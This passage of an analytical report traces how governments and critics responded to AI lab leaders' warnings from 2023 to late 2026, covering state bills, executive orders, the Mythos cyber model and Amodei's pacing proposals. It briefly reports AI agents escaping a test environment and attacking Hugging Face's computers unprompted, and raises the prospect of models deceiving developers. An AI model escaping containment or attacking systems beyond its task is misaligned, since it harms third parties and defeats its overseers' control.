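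Obsolete also quoted an unnamed employee of a leading lab who had discussed the question privately with "basically everyone relevant". The employee did not think that hype or regulatory capture was a strong motive and said that the worry was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is a second-hand account from someone inside the industry, and it dates from about 2023. But it covers what the leaders say in private, which their essays and testimony cannot.

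## How governments responded, 2023 to August 2026

Few officials hear what lab leaders say in private, so most have had to judge their warnings from testimony, letters and essays, and more recently from what the models can do. In 2023 American senators welcomed Sam Altman's request for regulation. In 2025 the White House accused Anthropic of spreading fear to gain an advantage. In spring 2026 it rushed to find out what an Anthropic model could do to the country's banks.

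### The welcome of 2023

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

The senators plainly liked Altman, but they may not have taken in his gravest warning. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, had to point out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Lawmakers were similarly concerned with jobs in January 2026, when Frazier wrote that members of both parties kept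 asking him about whole occupations disappearing immediately.

Altman had proposed a licensing system that would let the government block models. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law that September, but Congress never passed it. President Joe Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October. It used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. The order did not let officials stop a release.

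British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He said Britain would not rush to regulate because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, though nothing obliged them to. Britain also founded a public body, now called the AI Security Institute, to do the testing.

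In 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak repeated the most severe warning that lab leaders had signed, yet concluded that no binding rule was needed yet. Their talk of extinction did not make them look ridiculous to him, but it didn't persuade him to adopt strong regulation either.

The friendly reception had other causes too. ChatGPT had made AI famous within months, and several senators said they had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the danger, and he had no company to promote. Sunak was looking for an area where Britain could lead. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which gave him more to worry about.

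### Two bills in California

California came closer than Congress to imposing binding rules on AI companies. In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a strict bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Both bills dealt with catastrophic harm from the largest models, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster.

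| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heaviest duties only for companies above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Follow a written safety plan, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
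| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Lukewarm | In favour |
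| OpenAI | Against | Did not endorse it |
| Governor | Vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Signed it on 29 September 2025 |

SB 1047 would have put a legal limit on releases, roughly what Altman and Amodei had each asked the Senate for in 2023. Neither man's company backed it strongly. In July 2024 Anthropic offered support only if Wiener changed the bill. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing harm rather than for taking poor precautions beforehand, and to drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

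OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Obsolete, which covered the debate, thought few of the companies' arguments held up under scrutiny. Musk said it was a difficult decision but that California should probably pass the bill.

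In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a company used a model for something risky. He then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on better rules. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, in a report that Wiener used as the basis for SB 53.

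SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same weakness he criticized in the bill he vetoed. It selects models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold, and ignores what companies use them for. Obsolete's explanation for the veto was that Newsom gave in to political and industry pressure. A more charitable explanation may be that a crude threshold does less harm when the law requires little of the companies it covers. Under either explanation, the burden on companies mattered more than the veto message suggests.

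The bills differed in more than their strictness:

- By 2025 Newsom had advice from experts he had chosen himself, so signing SB 53 meant accepting his own panel's conclusions.
- In 2024 he could leave the matter to a federal government that was already collecting safety tests. By late 2025 Donald Trump had scrapped that system, and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.
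- Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed SB 1047. SB 53 met no comparable revolt inside the governor's party.
- Leading labs were already publishing safety frameworks by 2025, and a new European code of practice asked for much the same, so SB 53 required little that they weren't doing.

Anthropic's support may also have helped SB 53 pass, but that support was partly a result of the bill's modest requirements. The company endorsed the bill because it contained what Anthropic already wanted, so its passage doesn't show how much the endorsement helped.

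The two bills are nearly useless as evidence about tone, because 2024 and 2025 did not differ only in how lab leaders warned about risk. They are decent evidence that a law passes more easily when it requires less. Similarly, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to weaken it, including by cutting the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

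Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, revives one of SB 1047's tougher provisions. Amodei listed it among the transparency bills that Anthropic had supported, but it will also require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Washington in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed another order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained of a "general atmosphere of fear"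 in international efforts to govern AI.

Vance was attacking both the speakers' sincerity and their proposals. Obsolete noted in late 2024 that he and Senator Ted Cruz were already making versions of this argument, before either had any power over federal AI policy. They had reached it while Altman was sounding more cheerful and Amodei was writing about curing diseases, so a backlash against years of alarming talk may not explain it.

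A quarrel more directly about tone broke out in October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech in his newsletter, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child that turned out to be a pile of clothes when the light went on. With AI, he argued, the light reveals real creatures. He found it "inherently very scary" that systems showed signs of knowing their own situation while nobody could fully explain or predict what was happening inside them. His proposal was modest in comparison, urging the public to make AI companies monitor their systems and publish more about them.

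David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. Sacks objected to both the fear and the laws in the same post, and it is unclear which bothered him more. A calmer essay would have given him a less useful quotation, but he could still have objected to the laws. He was also not a neutral judge of motives, because he and Anthropic had a separate disagreement over money and strategy. Sacks wanted to loosen the controls on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic wanted to keep them.

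The case doesn't fit well with the idea that leaders can protect their credibility by asking for little. SB 53 is the least demanding kind of proposal, and Sacks still called Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture. To someone who thinks AI needs hardly any regulation, a disclosure law looks like a first step toward broader regulation when its supporters describe AI as a creature.

Amodei answered a week later, without defending Clark's imagery. He wrote that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" and that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties wanted the same thing. He also described the company's work with federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he said he strongly agreed with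 Vance's recent remarks about pursuing uses of AI that help people, such as medical breakthroughs. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also spoke up for Anthropic (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025), but he was a large donor to Democrats, so his support was unlikely to help much with Trump's staff.

In December Amodei went to Washington to meet officials and senators. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that he stressed that he, like Trump, wanted America and its allies to win the AI race. The softer approach brought no visible change in policy. The administration threatened to sue states over their AI laws and, in spring 2026, pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills. By then the administration had a further grievance against Anthropic,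 a dispute over military uses of Claude in which the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei offered his own explanation for officials' resistance in June 2026. He wrote that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and found it hard to believe that it needed special rules. If he is right, better wording would not have helped much, because officials needed to see more capable AI first.

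On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. It did not release the model to the public but shared it with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the model's findings. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine.

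A sceptic could check these claims, because the people who maintain the software had confirmed the flaws by fixing them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, also tested the model. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

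The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

About a week before the Mythos preview was released, US Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Vance had mocked hand-wringing about AI fourteen months earlier, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that he had grown increasingly worried after a White House briefing on the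 model and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed that the meeting was about financial stability, separate from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles wanted to hear him out and work out which of the claims were nonsense (*Scoop*, 2026). Both sides agreed to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting.

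Anthropic's restraint looks like a costly signal, since it gave up sales of its best model, though how costly is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, as saying on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. If officials had pressed for it, the decision is weaker evidence of Amodei's sincerity. The White House also suspected, and Anthropic denied, that the company lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, in which case it would have lost few sales by holding the model back.

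### The executive order

By early May the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had ridiculed. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models. Hassett suggested a stronger measure, requiring new models to be licensed in much the same way that new drugs must be approved.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had left his post but was still influential, had phoned Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead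 over China. One source called the order "just something doomers wanted".

The draft order was mild. It would have let companies voluntarily show the government their most capable models 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as modest an intervention as the government could draft. The word "doomer" had evidently become a reason to reject a policy without looking closely at what it required, and the label could be applied to this order even if no lab leader had used frightening language about it.

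Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a public ceremony. Sacks had secured a shorter review and kept it voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests. The revised order kept the ban on compulsory licensing.

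### What a demonstration changed

Mythos Preview got officials' attention within days, which years of warnings had not done with this administration, but it had much less effect on policy. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that worries about the model had done very little to change the government's overall approach, since most big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Amodei thanked the administration for an incremental step, but wrote in the same essay that such early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

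The Week's *AI* lists the model as only one of three changes behind the White House's shift. Local anger about data centres was growing among Trump's voters, the midterm elections were approaching, and his poll numbers were falling. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-supporting right had called for compulsory testing. Sacks no longer ran AI policy from inside the White House, and Bessent, whom banks trusted, had taken up the subject. In April, unauthorised users had got into Mythos through an outside supplier, which made the danger of its spreading hard to dismiss.

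Some security experts thought officials had overreacted. A Reuters analysis in May, which Insurance Journal published as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), pointed out that AI tools for finding flaws were not new and that the harder part came after the flaws were found. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cyber official at the FBI, noted that America's adversaries had become very good at hacking without AI. On this view, the announcement had its effect partly by causing alarm, regardless of what the model could do.

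Anthropic had also changed its wording by April, so what happened that month is not evidence that demonstrations work better than words. Anthropic wrote about bugs in named programs and warned that the consequences "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. It did not mention extinction. The people it most needed to convince, bankers and intelligence officials, already worried about cyberattacks and could respond to this threat by patching their software. According to Kim Witte's account of fear, a frightening message should work best under those conditions. A chilling essay about hacking with no model behind it might have persuaded them a little, and a demonstration of a less familiar danger might have persuaded them less.

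On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it led the company to switch both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, Fortune (2026) reported.

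Lutnick eased the restriction for a list of approved organisations two weeks later. He lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. For those 18 days the government exercised something close to the blocking power that Amodei had asked for that month, but without the safeguards he wanted on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that a government with no settled process would overreach when alarmed.

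Officials had also come to believe in a narrower danger than the one lab leaders usually describe. The June order selects models for review based only on their skill at cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers would not qualify.

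## The call to slow down in autumn 2026 and its reception

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without being told to, attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a small example of both AI hacking, which officials already took seriously, and AI escaping its makers' control, which lab leaders had warned about for years. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced such break-outs about a week apart, and both paused some of their tests to add monitoring. Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

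### A resignation and an estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his thread had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier announcement that he was resigning from OpenAI.

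As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it a sham. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had grasped it but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful won.

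The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes Coxon as writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, it is a mistake to discount a chief executive's warning as exaggeration, because the warning understates the fear. Coxon had quit the industry, so he had less reason than most insiders to promote its products. But outsiders can't check private conversations, and a man frightened enough to resign may have talked mostly with colleagues who felt the same way.

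The next day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fear marketing might explain the estimate, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful, but it doesn't explain the admission well. A company about to sell shares gains little when a senior employee writes that the company doesn't know how to make its future product safe.

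Stanciuc thought the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seemed to believe the danger was real, but nobody thought one company could reduce it by stopping, because a less worried rival would take the lead.

OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down further, perhaps together with other labs. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) noted that in 2023 he had rejected an open letter calling for a pause, saying it missed technical nuance.

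### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refused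 to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder ones had happened at Anthropic.

This warning is narrower than Hubinger's and easier to test. Amodei described a particular kind of damage, starting from an event that had already happened, and gave a period ending in September 2027. He still hedged, writing only that such an attack might become possible.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
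2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Amodei borrowed the idea of resident evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Without it, a company could announce a slowdown and carry on as before.

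He also explained why slowing down had "made little sense" to him in 2023. It was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn how to control later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the uses he had in mind: running the labs more carefully, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

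The argument explains why time for research is worth more now than it was in 2023, but it doesn't cover every reason for a slowdown. Amodei also wrote that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate, and legislators could have used that time just as well in 2023, regardless of what models could do then. He was also less opposed to slowing down in 2023 than the essay suggests. His Senate testimony that year accepted delay as a side effect of safety rules, whereas he now wanted it for its own sake.

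### Three endorsements

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* collected these replies with one from Rishi Sunak, who had been in no rush to regulate as British prime minister. Sunak now wrote that voluntary testing before release had been right for 2023, but "It isn't enough now." He had become an adviser to Anthropic, so his change of position is not independent support.

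The three endorsements differed more than they appeared to. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His position abandons the main point of the essay, because Amodei fears a loop inside the laboratories in which models help build their successors, and a model withheld from the public may still do that.

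In a series of posts on 14 September, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: people might lose control of the future to it, or one person or company might use it to impose a vision on everyone else. He wrote that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, but that pacing did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that he saw the greatest need for government in international coordination and wanted companies to do what they could by themselves first. Amodei wanted government help sooner, to let American companies coordinate with each other.

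Aditya Sinha's complaint that the endorsers gave up nothing is a little unfair to Altman, because he made a promise that others could hold him to, but it fits Musk well. Hassabis's position was different because he had handed over the running of DeepMind in August and could no longer slow its model development himself. Google released four frontier models between the middle of October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although a Google manager had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

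### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump refused to slow down. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and says Altman tried to flatter him in reply by suggesting that a deal could win him the Nobel Peace Prize.

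Two weeks later Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign an accord on AI safety. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which makes it weaker than even a disclosure law, the lowest rung of the ladder of requests. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, treated it as the solution.

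That same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to ban superintelligence.

Trump's language continued to soften. In October he set up a task force on AI under his director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In two months he had gone from denying the danger to admitting part of it, though his position on binding rules had hardly changed.

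Sanders, by contrast, announced the day after Coxon resigned that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He cited the fears of the people building AI as evidence. When Amodei's essay came out, Sanders called it a start but not enough, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease up on the accelerator. He wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty at their coming summit. The two leaders agreed only on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded.

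Chinese critics saw the essay as an attempt to hold their country back. Alberto reports that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Their reading had some basis in the essay, where Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while America maintained export controls on chips. He was asking China to trust an agreement proposed by someone who also wanted to keep it behind. He might reply that democracies can safely slow down only if they have a lead, but that argument gives Beijing hardly any reason to accept the plan, even if it gives Washington one.

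### When rivals agree to go slower

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, because customers then get less for their money. A pacing agreement between AI companies could look like such an agreement. Amodei admitted in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

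On 18 September, six days after the essay, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Writers in The American Conservative and Washington Monthly, magazines that seldom agree politically, also saw the push as cartel behavior.

The suspicion is reasonable even if the leaders are sincere. Competing companies spend enormous sums on training and research, and an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less without any falling behind. Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as having the advantage that developers would not have to give up their commercial position. Because this makes the plan easier for companies to accept, their support for it is weaker evidence that they are afraid.

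Altman's answer means that lab leaders can't use antitrust law as an excuse for not slowing down, because a company is always free to delay its own model. A leader who promises to slow down once the law allows an agreement can wait for years. By November lawyers were publishing advice, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), for companies that wanted to cooperate anyway. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce that month opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

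A law that requires every company to wait would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey it have not made a private agreement with each other.

### Critics who believed him

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he objected to Amodei being the one to control the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He wanted people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

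Karpf's objection would still apply even if AI lab leaders could prove they were sincere. If a few companies may be about to build something catastrophic, their leaders' good faith is a poor substitute for outside control. The more alarming Amodei's account is, the stronger this argument becomes, so an executive who persuades people that the danger is real may also persuade them that he should not be in charge of it.

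On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged worried employees to quit. Anthropic has always defended its existence by arguing that careful people should be at the frontier, so Bengio was rejecting the company's strategy while sharing its fears. People who leave can speak more freely, but, as Coxon's case shows, they can no longer see what the company is doing or argue against it from within.

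### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which moved from agreements between companies to law. It partly met Karpf's objection, since Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution. He proposed five principles for federal legislation, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) set out:

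- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers before they train a model and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and a regulator may ban the release of one that is too dangerous.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes compulsory.
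- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A new frontier model may not help to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law also addresses the overall rate at which capabilities advance.

The second principle largely repeats what Amodei asked for in June, but the fourth is new. He compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without ending it. If each model starts work on the next as soon as it exists, people may never have time to find its faults, and any hidden ones could pass to its successor. A wait gives people a fixed period to look for them. According to The Straits Times, METR had found in November that AI's help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Amodei wrote that no AI could yet build its successor alone, but that one might soon be able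 to.

Two other parts of the request would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He opposed any broad federal override of state laws, so his company could face stricter rules in some states. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they had complied with the new law. A company seeking lenient regulation would usually ask for the opposite of both, and in its June plan OpenAI had asked for federal law to replace state rules on the same risks.

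Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but doubted how well the promise of employee-like access was working in practice. He wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs had trade secrets to protect and full access was expensive and awkward. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Amodei refuses to stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and a universal pause would remove that fear. He would then have to justify continuing solely by the benefits of AI and his belief that he can build it safely.

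Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the opposite complaint. He objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. Le Pogam expected the large labs to write the rules and then keep others out. He concluded, "It's Skynet with a press office," referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

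OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. Altman wrote that this was not a natural position for him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

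They wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. They suggested that the best basis for these thresholds was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on the measure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Scores can be compared only if companies test their models on the same text, and they do not show whether a model will deceive anyone.

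Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves, while Altman's thresholds limit how far it may go. For policy, it matters more that Amodei asked Congress for a law and OpenAI proposed shared standards for the industry. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The wording is drastic, but the commitment requires nothing of the company until it has to decide whether building superintelligence would mean giving up that control.

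### Was the delay a costly signal?

Anthropic backed its November proposals by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promising to wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

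Whether any of this proves that Amodei is afraid depends on whether a leader who was only pretending would have done the same.

| Step | Possible cost to Anthropic | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Part of a lead that Amodei measures in months | Neither date, though a legal filing mentions the delay |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model does capability research | Two weeks of faster research for each such model | Little, since Anthropic decides which work counts as safety |
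| Pause in general releases | Sales | Whether releases stop, but not whether a model was ready |
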